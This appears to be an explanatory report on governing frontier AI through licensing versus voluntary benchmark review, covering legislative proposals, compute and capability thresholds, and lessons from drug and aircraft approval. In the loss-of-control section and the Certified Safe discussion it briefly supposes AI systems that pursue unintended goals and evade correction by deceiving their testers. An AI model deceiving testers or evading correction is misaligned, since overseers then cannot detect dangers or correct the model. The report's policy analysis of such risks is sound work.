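# Licensing and voluntary benchmark review as ways to govern frontier AI

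## What a license requires and what a voluntary benchmark review asks

Frontier models are general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Governments have two main ways to influence their release, licensing and voluntary benchmark review, and many schemes lie between the two. Under licensing, it is unlawful to develop or release a model without permission from an authority. Under voluntary benchmark review, release remains lawful without permission. The government uses tests to identify models of concern, and officials invite the developers of those models to give the government early access.

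### The models, their makers and the harms at issue

Frontier models can be defined by the danger they could pose as well as by their rank among other models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could pose severe risks to public safety. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry without separate training for each task. Anderljung and colleagues chose the word "could" because many of the rules they proposed would apply before anyone knew what a model was able to do. A model that a newer rival has overtaken is no longer at the frontier by rank, but it keeps its abilities and can still meet the paper's definition. Narrow systems can also be dangerous, but the paper leaves them to other rules. It cites a drug-discovery system that produced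 more than 40,000 candidates when researchers set it to look for toxic molecules.

Few companies can afford to build a frontier model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing, estimated that training the most capable models then cost over 100 million dollars, and projected that the cost would reach a billion by 2027 if the trend held. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, as catching up with them.

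The models these companies produce are easy to copy. Training fixes a model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behavior, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying to train it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted the weights on several websites. No authority can recall a model once its weights have been posted publicly, which is why so much of the debate focuses on the moment of release.

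The main harms in dispute are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, has chapters on all three and also covers wider issues such as jobs.

Cyberattack is the most concrete of these risks. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help an intruder exploit them. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* describes how Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic also used that skill for defense, setting up a project with firms such as JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft to patch the flaws the model had found. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the expert review's point that it is hard to restrict harmful uses without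 slowing defensive ones.

The evidence on biological and chemical weapons is less settled. Models can write laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot failed procedures. In a statement issued in London in April 2026, scientists warned that better models are lowering the expertise needed to misuse biology (cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, 2026). The expert review is more reserved. According to Inside Privacy's summary, making a biological or chemical weapon involves practical obstacles that no text removes, and how much models add to the real risk remains very uncertain. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) showed that Wikipedia gave pointers much like those students had obtained from chatbots in 2023, though this comparison is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

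Loss of control can happen without a malicious user. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists it under malfunctions, separately from malicious use. A system might pursue something its developer did not intend and evade correction, for instance by deceiving its testers. This could begin inside the company before any release, so a rule that applies only at release might come too late.

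### From a promise to a license

Schemes differ in how much they take out of the developer's hands. The table runs from the least to the most.

| Degree of control | How it works |
|---|---|
| Published promise | The developer states in public what it will do before release. No authority can hold it to that. |
| Invited testing | A government body asks for early access and tests the model. The developer may decline. |
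| Duty to notify | The developer must tell an authority that it plans to train or release a model. |
| Duty to test and report | The developer must assess the model and hand over the results. It may then release. |
| Audit | An outside examiner checks the developer's tests, records and security against a standard. |
| Power to stop a release afterwards | The developer releases without asking. The authority can later order the model off the market. |
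| Pre-clearance | The authority reviews each model, and release is unlawful until it approves. |
| License to train | The developer needs permission before training begins. |

Six AI and chip companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a published promise, at the White House in September 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, largely welcomed it as a path to self-regulation, while a Common Dreams opinion piece, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, dismissed it as close to no regulation. Invited testing has a longer history in the United States. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement body, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to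 publish the results, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

A government can also move toward licensing in stages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a path in which developers first notify the government of a planned training run, later submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually may have to wait for approval. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties but does not require prior approval.

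Guha and colleagues define licensing as a system in which the law forbids an activity to anyone without a license. Under pre-clearance, an authority licenses each model separately. An authority can also license a company, much as it would a bank, and the license then covers what the company does for as long as it keeps to the conditions. Both kinds of license shift the burden of proof to the developer. An authority that can only stop a release afterwards has to find the danger itself, whereas pre-clearance requires the developer to show that the model is safe. *Certified Safe* bases that demonstration on experiments with the product itself.

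A license to train applies even earlier. *Certified Safe* proposes that a developer first submit the details of the model, a timetable, an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow, and proof of its security measures. Anderljung and colleagues favor starting this early because someone can steal a model before release, and because developers often use a model internally, or try it on a small group, well before they offer it to the public. They would still reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other rules appear inadequate.

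A scheme's name is a poor guide to whether it counts as licensing. Registration normally means that a business only has to file a form. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing the costs and benefits of each one, and Guha and colleagues count that as licensing in practice.

### Benchmarks and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers score in the same way for every model so that they can compare the results. A simple example is MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing yields 25 percent. According to *Certified Safe*, a model from before 2020 scored 32.4 percent, experts who answered questions in their own subjects scored 89.8 percent, and Google's Gemini Ultra had reached 90 percent by 2024.

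None of those figures shows whether a model is dangerous. To assess that, testers need tasks that resemble the harm, such as breaking into a practice network, and somebody has to decide what score is too high. That score is called a capability threshold, and the authority treats any model that exceeds it as needing review. A compute threshold is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and rules apply to any model trained with more than a stated number of them.

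A license is a legal power rather than a test, so a regime can have a benchmark, a license, both or neither. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), better known as Executive Order 14409, provides for a classified benchmark and a voluntary review of up to 30 days, and disclaims any licensing requirement. US export licensing works without a benchmark. Officials review the facts of each transaction, and no standard test decides the outcome. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan in mid-2026 that would eventually have both. TechCentral reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, and once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. A company's bare promise to be careful involves neither. Making a benchmark more accurate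 gives nobody the power to stop a release, and officials who can refuse a license still need a way to tell which models are safe.

### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Five questions show how any two schemes differ: what triggers review, who tests, who decides, what happens if the authority does not respond, and what happens to those who refuse to take part.

The choice of trigger is largely between compute and capability. A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold, so the threshold can govern training as well as release. But compute is only a proxy for capability. Better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model, as Anderljung and colleagues note, and *Certified Safe* concedes that a compute threshold may fail to exclude safe models. A capability threshold is based on what matters, but it can't be applied until there is a model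 to test.

The testers may be the developer's own staff, a government institute or a private body. Developers know their models best but also have the most to gain from a reassuring result. *Certified Safe* borrows a division of labor from aircraft certification, in which the regulator writes the requirements, the developer plans an experiment to meet each one, and the regulator checks the outcome. Hassabis would give the work to a body funded by industry and governed by a mostly independent board. Any tester needs skill, time and full access to the model. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a shallow audit can give false assurance.

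Under a voluntary review, the developer still decides whether to release a model, whatever the tests show. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models. According to TechCentral, he differs from the other company heads mainly over who should hold that authority.

Authorities often run late, so it matters what happens when they miss a deadline. Under deemed approval, the developer may then release the model. This protects developers from delay, but it also means that an overworked office lets models through unexamined. Under the opposite default, the developer can't release without an answer, so an overworked office ends up blocking models that nobody decided to ban. The American drug law of 1938 set a deadline of the first kind. It gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny a new drug, according to *Certified Safe*, and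 Congress extended the period to 180 days in 1962. In a voluntary review, a late answer has no legal effect because the developer doesn't need one to release the model.

Refusing to take part is unlawful under a license and may bring a fine under a duty to report. Under a voluntary scheme it carries no legal penalty, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Refusing can still have practical consequences. Hassabis expects developers to want the tests, since being tested marks a company as important. The government can also put pressure on developers. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a newsletter essay, contends that the American scheme turned within weeks into de facto licensing, in which no law requires approval but developers wait for it anyway.

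### Two kinds of error, and the alternative of liability

Any authority that sorts models into dangerous and safe will make some false approvals, which let dangerous models through, and some false refusals, which hold back safe ones. Suppose an authority reviews 100 models, 10 of them dangerous, and its test flags 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. It has made 2 false approvals and 9 false refusals. If it lowers the threshold to catch a ninth dangerous model, it may flag 18 safe ones. Only a better test can reduce both kinds of error at once, because moving the threshold reduces one by increasing the other.

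A false approval is easier to see than a false refusal because it may end in a disaster with a known date and victims. A false refusal does harm by delaying or preventing benefits, such as a new medicine or a patch for a software flaw. If a model's abilities serve defense as well as attack, refusing it can itself make people less safe.

An authority can attach conditions to a license instead of refusing it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a developer might release a model that has both severe risks and safe uses with checks on who its customers are, limits on how they use it, and close monitoring. They would reserve refusal for severe risks that no safeguard reliably contains.

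Under liability, a developer can release a model when it likes, but a court can make it pay if the model causes harm. Nobody has to predict the harm, and the prospect of paying gives the developer a reason to take care. But liability depends on an identifiable cause, a victim who can sue and a company that can afford the damages. The Common Dreams piece argues that the last condition would fail in a catastrophe because no fund or insurance policy could cover the losses, so only control before release is adequate. A country can require a license and still let victims sue.

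Supporters of licensing argue that a frontier model might cause harms too large to undo or compensate for, so its developer should have to satisfy a public authority before releasing it. Supporters of voluntary review argue that nobody can yet write a sound standard for a technology with so many uses. They also argue that a government can learn what it needs to know through early access to models, without a legal requirement that delays useful work and concentrates power.

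## The proposals to license frontier AI, and whether a license could reach every developer

On April 19, 2023, Jason Matheny, the head of the research organization RAND, told the US Senate Armed Services Committee that the country needed a licensing regime for frontier AI. In the passage that Anderljung and colleagues quote, he asked for controls on the models and on the computing power behind them. He wanted the government to be able to say that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world", especially not with America's competitors.

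Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a broader request at another Senate hearing on May 16, urging Congress to set up an agency that would license every project above a certain level of capability, enforce safety standards and revoke licenses where necessary. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, which quotes him, objects that licensing alone would not be enough, especially if it covered only projects above that level. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, soon made a similar appeal. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, told Congress that he wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with the power to weigh the risks and benefits of large deployments.

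In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law. According to *Certified Safe*, a developer would have to maintain four programs to hold a license: risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (control over the data that goes into a model) and harmful incident reporting. Regulators could audit any company that applied. These conditions cover how a company operates, so the framework is closer to licensing a bank than to approving each model before release.

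Licensing had some public support. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent favored a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent. But the Biden administration's 2023 executive order only required developers to report certain test results. That November, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) advised against a single "super-regulator" for AI, arguing that its powers would overlap with those of existing agencies. It preferred incident reports and outside audits, which would inform the government without a drastic increase in staff. By July 2024, AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) called any enforcement before a product reaches the market "a distant prospect".

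### A license to deploy and a license to develop

Anderljung and colleagues worked the idea out in more detail. The group of 24 included several employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They wanted safety standards first, and they considered three ways to make developers follow them. Companies could certify themselves. A supervisory authority could punish breaches with publicity, fines and, in egregious cases, exclusion from the market. Or the law could require a license, which has the advantage of letting the authority act before harm occurs.

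A deployment license would allow a developer to offer a model widely as long as the developer kept to the standards. The group doubted that this would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. It cited the risk of theft, the early internal use of models, and the possibility that a company may never intend to release a model. The company might instead use the model to develop intellectual property and sell that. A deployment license would not cover such a model, however dangerous it was.

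They therefore suggest a development license as a complement. To get one, a developer might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of risks and incidents, and assess the risks of each new training run before starting it. Officials who oversee training would also learn about new abilities sooner and could adjust the rules. Small developers might need subsidies to meet the cost. There are precedents for control this early. Americans who keep certain dangerous pathogens must in most cases register with the government, undergo a security assessment and accept inspections, even if they only do research.

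Once a model exists, its assessed risk would determine how the developer may release it. Testers may find no severe risk in a model but remain unsure, perhaps because later modifications could make it more capable. In that case, Anderljung and colleagues propose keeping its weights away from risky recipients and monitoring it for a period, such as 12 months, before treating it as safe.

Their support for all this was conditional. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could impose burdens out of proportion to the danger, and that premature rules might lock in a poor understanding of the technology. They also conceded that no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities existed yet. A licensing authority needs such tests to have good grounds for granting or refusing a license.

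### The gates in *Certified Safe*

*Certified Safe*, written during a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, turns these ideas into a procedure adapted from the certification of new aircraft types. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would oversee each model through five phases, and the developer would need the agency's approval to move from one to the next.

The developer first reports how much computation it plans to use. A project above 10^26 FLOP, a threshold taken from the Biden order, must go through the licensing process. Smaller projects can normally go ahead without it, although the agency could require it for one with an unusual design. No model in existence in 2024 had crossed the threshold.

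Before training, the developer applies for a training authorization. The application includes the technical details, timetable, proof of security, intended users and safety measures for the training period. The most demanding part is the forecast of the model's abilities, which must cover intermediate stages of training and include a margin of error. A board of agency officials and independent machine-learning experts checks the application. The developer has a reason to forecast honestly, because overestimating the model's abilities means paying for unnecessary security, and underestimating them may lead the board to halt the training later.

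During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model against the forecast. If the model is already the best in the world a third of the way through and still improving quickly, the board may order a pause. Meanwhile, the two sides draw up the list of requirements and the plan of experiments for the final review. The next phase begins once both documents are approved and the finished model is delivered.

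The developer then runs the experiments and tries to draw out the model's worst behavior. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones. If the board finds that the model fails a requirement, the developer can alter the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission for a narrower use. The approval document lists the permitted uses and makes every other use illegal.

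After release, the developer and the agency periodically repeat the tests, the developer reports incidents, and inspectors visit. The agency can impose fines, or suspend or revoke the approval.

The proposal depends on a list of requirements, which *Certified Safe* does not supply. It calls for specific requirements that experiments can demonstrate and that together cover every serious danger. Aircraft rules, for example, require emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. For AI, the paper suggests requiring a sufficiently low rate of harmful answers on a test of social bias. A requirement that specific is much harder to write for a model that might deceive its testers, and the paper acknowledges that a very specific list can miss important dangers while giving an illusion of safety.

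### The argument for licensing

The case for licensing rests on four premises:

1. Some of the harms that a frontier model could cause are irreversible.
2. The developer does not bear their full cost.
3. Only a binding rule reaches a developer that does not want to take precautions.
4. The burden of proof should lie with whoever knows the model best, which is the developer.

If all four hold, the law should forbid release until the developer has satisfied an authority that the model is safe.

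Most people accept that some harms are irreversible, but they disagree about how likely a given model is to cause them. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that nobody can yet assign probabilities to many of the feared events, and that nobody may have imagined some of the dangers. They warn against basing the strictest rule on the worst imaginable outcome, because people would respond to a danger as it developed. But they also see a flaw in learning only from experience, since recovery from the most severe harms may be very difficult. This is a good reason to control models that could plausibly do such damage, but not to license the rest. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if it significantly raised the risk compared with what people could already do without the model.

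The harm from a disaster would fall mostly on people who had no say in the release. *Certified Safe* adds that competition rewards companies for cutting corners, and cites a press report that OpenAI had pushed its safety team to hurry its tests to meet a launch date. That is only one incident, and companies also have reputations to protect and lawsuits to fear. Even if developers would bear too little of the harm, that shows only that the government should act, not that it should require licenses. Fines or liability could also make developers pay, while leaving release lawful. Licensing has the advantage when the damage would exceed anything the developer could pay, so this premise depends heavily on the one about irreversible harm. Officials' incentives are skewed too, because they would share the blame for a disaster but lose little by delaying a useful model.

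A voluntary scheme, almost by definition, can't compel an unwilling developer. A license is binding, but so is a duty to test and report. Licensing adds a regulator's veto, which matters if a developer would rather pay a fine than wait, or if the harm would come before any fine. Enforcement is still a problem even with a veto. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. These were well-known companies under close supervision, though the FDA had already given them the approval they wanted.

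The burden of proof is the hardest of the four to judge. Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. They explain that the combination works because a company that has to satisfy a strict regulator will test more and follow the regulator's methods. If the company plans to submit another product, it also has reason to behave well. The veto thus brings out information that might otherwise stay inside the company.

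But the burden of proof only helps if somebody can meet it. A drug company can, because specialists know that drugs often damage the liver, know how to measure the damage, and can observe it in large trials. Carpenter and Ezell find no such established indicators for catastrophic risk from AI, and regard this as perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. If nobody can show that a model is safe or dangerous, the outcome depends almost entirely on who has to prove what. A strict authority would refuse nearly everything, and a lenient one would approve models based on tests that measure something other than catastrophic risk.

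It is also somewhat unclear what the authority would be approving. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same after approval, but other companies can train a finished model further or build software around it that lets it do more, and either change may alter the risk. The company that offers the model to the public may know less about it than the original developer, yet have more control over how people use it. The developer may therefore know the model best at the time of review but be poorly placed to vouch for it a year later.

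Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the conditions for licensing may not exist yet, but that better tests and experience with lighter rules could help create them. In their account, American drug law began in 1906 with a power to remove products from the market and did not require review before sale until the 1930s. The argument for a license is therefore much stronger for a danger that testers can already measure, such as a model's skill at breaking into computer networks, than for one they can only describe.

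### Cheaper training and determined developers

Even a well-designed license would work only on developers it could bind. In the United States, it would first have to withstand legal challenges. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the First Amendment may give some protection to a model's algorithms or outputs but would not rule out regulation. An agency would need proper legal authority for its rules. The government would also have to define when a developer acquires a legal interest in a model, because the developer's right to a fair procedure depends on it. These requirements affect how a licensing law should be drafted more than whether to pursue one.

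The more basic objection is that the developers who most need a license are the least likely to apply for one. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that malicious developers would train their models without permission. A government could monitor the data centers where training takes place, but it would have to monitor more of them as training became cheaper, and it would need unprecedented cooperation from other countries.

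They support this with two figures. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image-recognition system to the same level of performance fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. At that pace, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be reproduced for about $2.3 million in seven years. They also estimated that Falcon, one of the most capable openly available language models of the time, would cost less than $1 million to train. Its training used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At the hourly prices they quote, that would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, which a great many organizations could afford. Their estimate therefore assumes a price near the bottom of the range.

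Kapoor and Narayanan concede that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but they think it would gain "at most" a few years before too many people could afford to train an equally capable model.

One reply is that frontier models have been getting more expensive to train. *Certified Safe* reports that investment in training the leading models was doubling every nine months. Runs of that size need large data centers, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the companies supplying the computing power could detect them even if the developer didn't disclose them. As long as only a few companies can afford such runs, an authority can keep track of them.

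This reply works for the newest models but not for older abilities. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best model of 2021, had 280 billion weights, and that by late 2023 a model with 7 billion outperformed it. If a certain level of skill in biology is dangerous, the first model to reach it will probably be expensive and easy to find, but a few years later a small model may reach it with computation far below the threshold. The authority could lower the threshold, but it would then have to supervise many more developers and would catch many harmless models. A license can therefore only postpone the danger from any given ability, and whether the delay is worth the trouble depends on what people do with the time.

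Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that nobody could enforce it, since a rule that developers can ignore doesn't keep competitors out. Both can be true only if the rule deters small, law-abiding companies but not malicious ones. That is plausible, but it means a license would have some effect. Most companies do not want to build their business on an illegal product. Fewer people would use unlicensed models, although a larger share of those who did would be willing to break the law.

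### What a four-month lead would buy

Open-weight models make the problem more urgent. Once a developer has paid to train a model and published its weights, anyone can download them without waiting for training to become cheap. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the frontier by about four months. If the nearest open model comes from a country where the license has no force, this short lag limits what a license on domestic developers can achieve.

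Suppose an American developer finishes a model with a dangerous ability, and a foreign developer posts an equally capable model four months later.

| Decision on the American model | American release | Foreign open release | Delay before the public can obtain the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval after one month | Month 1 | Month 4 | One month |
| Approval after six months | Month 6 | Month 4 | Four months |
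| Refusal | Never | Month 4 | Four months |

The delay lasts as long as the review or the lag, whichever is shorter. Once a review runs past four months, it gives no further protection against this ability, and customers can get from abroad what the domestic developer may not sell. A short review can still be useful if it leads to safeguards on the American model, because criminals would then have to wait until the fourth month for a version without them.

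The four-month figure is only a rough guide. It describes a general lag, and open models may be further behind, or closer, in the one skill that worries the authority. If it measures the time between public releases, the true lead is longer, because developers finish models before releasing them. Withholding a model might also slow foreign developers who learn from studying it. But some of the most capable models could one day come from abroad, and a domestic license would then gain no time.

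Four months is long enough to prepare some defenses but not others. Software companies can find and patch many flaws in that time if they get the model before the public does, as the firms working with Anthropic did with Mythos. A license does not itself give defenders that access, and an authority that holds a model back without providing it gains little from the delay. Defenses against biological weapons include screening by companies that make DNA to order, which would probably take more than four months to set up everywhere. For such a danger, the case for licensing depends on either a longer lead or defenses that already exist.

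The objection that a license could not reach every developer is weakest in the case of theft. A foreign government that steals an American model immediately erases the American lead. American law can bind the developer it steals from, so a development license with strict security conditions would partly protect that lead even though the license had no force abroad. *Certified Safe* cites RAND research that found current security inadequate and cast doubt on whether even large investments would stop the best-equipped states. A deployment license would do nothing about theft during training, because it applies only when the developer is ready to release the model.

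A government can also reach foreign developers by licensing the sale of a model rather than its production. A Chinese company would then need a license to sell to American customers. The requirement would cover paid services and the large businesses that use them, but would have little effect on someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately.

A license could reach every developer only if other countries adopted similar rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider this far more important for AI than for drugs, because the harm from a model can spread across borders and because strict rules in one country may drive laboratories to another. The history of drug regulation gives some reason for hope. Europe long had weaker standards than the United States, but it moved toward the American model rather than pulling American standards down, and many observers now regard its rules as the stricter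 of the two. However, approval regulation for drugs took most of a century to develop, and a license that had to wait for the same kind of agreement would arrive long after the models it was meant to control.

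## How licensing has worked for drugs and aircraft

The United States has required government approval for new drugs since 1938 and for new types of aircraft since the 1920s. Both sides of the AI debate cite the results, which give some support to each. In 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a newsletter essay written in reply, argues that drug approval has killed people by keeping treatments from them.

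### How a drug gets approved

A drug company needs permission to test a drug on people and again to sell it. After laboratory and animal tests, it sends the FDA the results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a guide for patients, reviewers then have 30 days to look for unreasonable risks to the volunteers. They can delay or stop the trial with a clinical hold, but they rarely do. More often they send comments on how to improve the trial.

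The trials have three phases, and the guide gives typical figures for each.

| Phase | People tested | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Gather more safety data and plan the larger trial | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug helps patients, and find rarer side effects | About 25 to 30% |

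At these rates, only six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. The trials therefore eliminate most drugs before officials have to decide whether to approve them.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. Its application to sell the drug must include everything it knows about the drug. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide once the application is complete. Doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists each examine their own part of the evidence. Because the agency relies on the company's own studies, inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data. An older FDA account says that there are 300 to 400 of these inspections a year and that about 3 percent find serious violations. A senior official makes the final decision. Since every drug has side effects, "safe" means that the benefits appear to outweigh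 the known risks. If the evidence falls short, the agency explains why in a letter, and the company can fix the problems, ask for a hearing or withdraw the application.

How much evidence a licensing agency requires depends partly on who runs it. The FDA traditionally asked for two large trials, though since 1997 the law has also allowed it to accept one trial with supporting evidence (Prasad and Makary, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, 2026). More than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one, according to BioPharma Dive. In February 2026, AP (2026) reported that one trial would become the default. Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, then a senior deputy, had announced the change in a medical journal without formal guidance or a new rule. Both had left by June, according to Skadden's *FDA Leadership Upheaval* (2026). An agency's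 leaders can therefore make licensing stricter or more lenient without a vote in Congress.

Supervision continues after approval because trials are too small to reveal every danger. Wardell (1978), in *Controls of Drug Utilization*, observed that a drug could go from at most a few thousand closely watched patients to several million in its first year on the market. The FDA collects reports of harm and can withdraw a drug, but it has little control over how doctors use it. They may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the agency has never reviewed, which is called off-label prescribing. Tabarrok, in *Assessing the FDA via the Anomaly of Off-Label Drug Prescribing*, cites a 1991 government study in which a third of cancer prescriptions were off-label. The AI license in *Certified Safe* would be stricter because it would cover only listed uses.

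### Thalidomide and the reform of 1962

Thalidomide is the standard example of a false approval that a regulator avoided. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, doctors in many countries gave this sedative to pregnant women, and it caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. Merrell applied to the FDA to sell it in the United States, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, one of only seven full-time reviewers. A drug could go on sale if the agency did not act within 60 days. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) recounts how, at the end of that period, she asked Merrell for better evidence. The company had not shown that the drug was safe, though she did not necessarily think it was dangerous.

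The burden of proof kept thalidomide off the American market, which scientific tests alone would probably not have done. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy*, a medical study of people born with the defects, notes that routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic. In *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, a critical study of the FDA, Gieringer (1985) reports that 13 of 22 later animal experiments also failed to show that it caused birth defects. He estimates that approval might have caused 10,000 to 19,000 casualties in the United States, and he suspects that the FDA would eventually have approved the drug without the reports of deformed babies from Europe. The delay worked because other countries had released thalidomide first. If they had all been as cautious as the United States, nobody would have learned of the danger until one of them released the drug.

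By 1962, about 20,000 American patients had received thalidomide anyway. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* calls this an unregulated clinical trial. Officials tied 17 births of deformed infants in the country to the drug. That year, Congress extended the FDA's control to trials on people and required participants' consent. It also made companies prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. This history supports the argument by Anderljung and colleagues that a license covering only release would miss harm during development.

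### How many lives delay has cost

The 1962 reform also made drugs slower and more expensive to develop. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had reduced the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that he found no sign that the missing drugs had been mainly ineffective. Gieringer is also critical of the FDA but doubts that the reform caused the whole decline. The slowdown began some months before the law took effect, and other countries had one too, perhaps because thalidomide had made companies and patients more careful. Still, the number of new drugs fell 54 percent in the United States relative to Britain, which suggests that regulation caused a large part of the decline.

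To estimate how many deaths FDA delays caused, Gieringer looked at how much new drugs had contributed to falling death rates from high blood pressure, stroke and other diseases. He assumed that a year's delay would postpone all of those gains by a year. On this basis, he estimated that the delays led to between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade. He also estimated that stricter American rules prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties a decade, including disabling injuries.

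These numbers are rough. After talking to medical experts, he made a best guess at the share of lives saved that was due to drugs. He also acknowledged that patients do not get a drug's full benefit as soon as officials approve it. Doctors made little use of blood pressure drugs for over a decade, until a public education campaign. On the other hand, his estimate leaves out nonfatal illness and any drugs that companies abandoned because of the cost of approval.

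Critics often illustrate the cost of delay with propranolol, one of a group of heart drugs called beta blockers. By their account, the FDA approved it in 1968, three years after Europe, and waited until 1978 to approve it for high blood pressure and angina, a type of chest pain. The newsletter essay says that experts put the cost of this and related delays at thousands of lives a year. But the best-known estimates are for two other beta blockers:

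- **Practolol.** Tabarrok reports an estimate by Wardell that this drug could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol also appears in Gieringer's table of drug disasters because it led to about 1,000 claims of injury in Britain, 100 of them severe.
- **Timolol.** The FDA estimated that this drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year by preventing second heart attacks. It approved that use in 1981. Gieringer multiplied the estimate by the seven years since the first clinical evidence for beta blockers in 1974, which gave a total of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

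The second calculation assumes that every patient who could benefit would have received a beta blocker from 1974. But the study that persuaded the FDA came out only in 1981, and the agency approved timolol for this use seven months later. Gieringer estimates that the seven-month delay led to 4,000 to 5,800 deaths, which are much easier to attribute to the regulator. Even that estimate may be too high. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) shows that doctors were still not giving the drugs to many eligible patients almost two decades later. Propranolol was also on sale throughout the 1970s, so doctors could have prescribed it off-label. Gieringer replies that doctors are usually reluctant to do so, though Tabarrok's figures suggest that many are willing.

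Delays in approving beta blockers probably caused thousands of deaths, but the larger estimates depend on generous assumptions, and none measures the effect of the propranolol delay alone. In 2000, Tabarrok conceded that nobody had done a large-scale study of deaths from slow approval.

He also questions whether the delays made drugs safer. Regulators later withdrew about 3 percent of approved drugs for safety reasons in the United States, 3 percent in Spain and 4 percent in Britain, and the differences were not statistically significant. Withdrawal rates are a weak test of safety, because a vigilant agency may withdraw more drugs, and a drug that harmed ten people counts the same as one that harmed thousands. There is better support for the claim that the FDA fears approving a harmful drug more than withholding a useful one. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) argues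 that the agency gives too much weight to the first error and too little to the second, partly to avoid blame.

### What user fees changed

Much of the delay in the FDA's own review turned out to be avoidable. Before the 1962 reform, an application took seven months on average, according to Tabarrok. Afterward it typically took two years or more, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* gives a figure of two to three years. In 1992, Congress allowed the agency to charge drug companies fees in return for meeting targets on review times, and the agency hired more reviewers. The current standard is 6 to 10 months, a large improvement, although these figures do not all measure exactly the same thing. Mulligan cites research that attributes large benefits to the 1992 changes, with minimal loss of safety.

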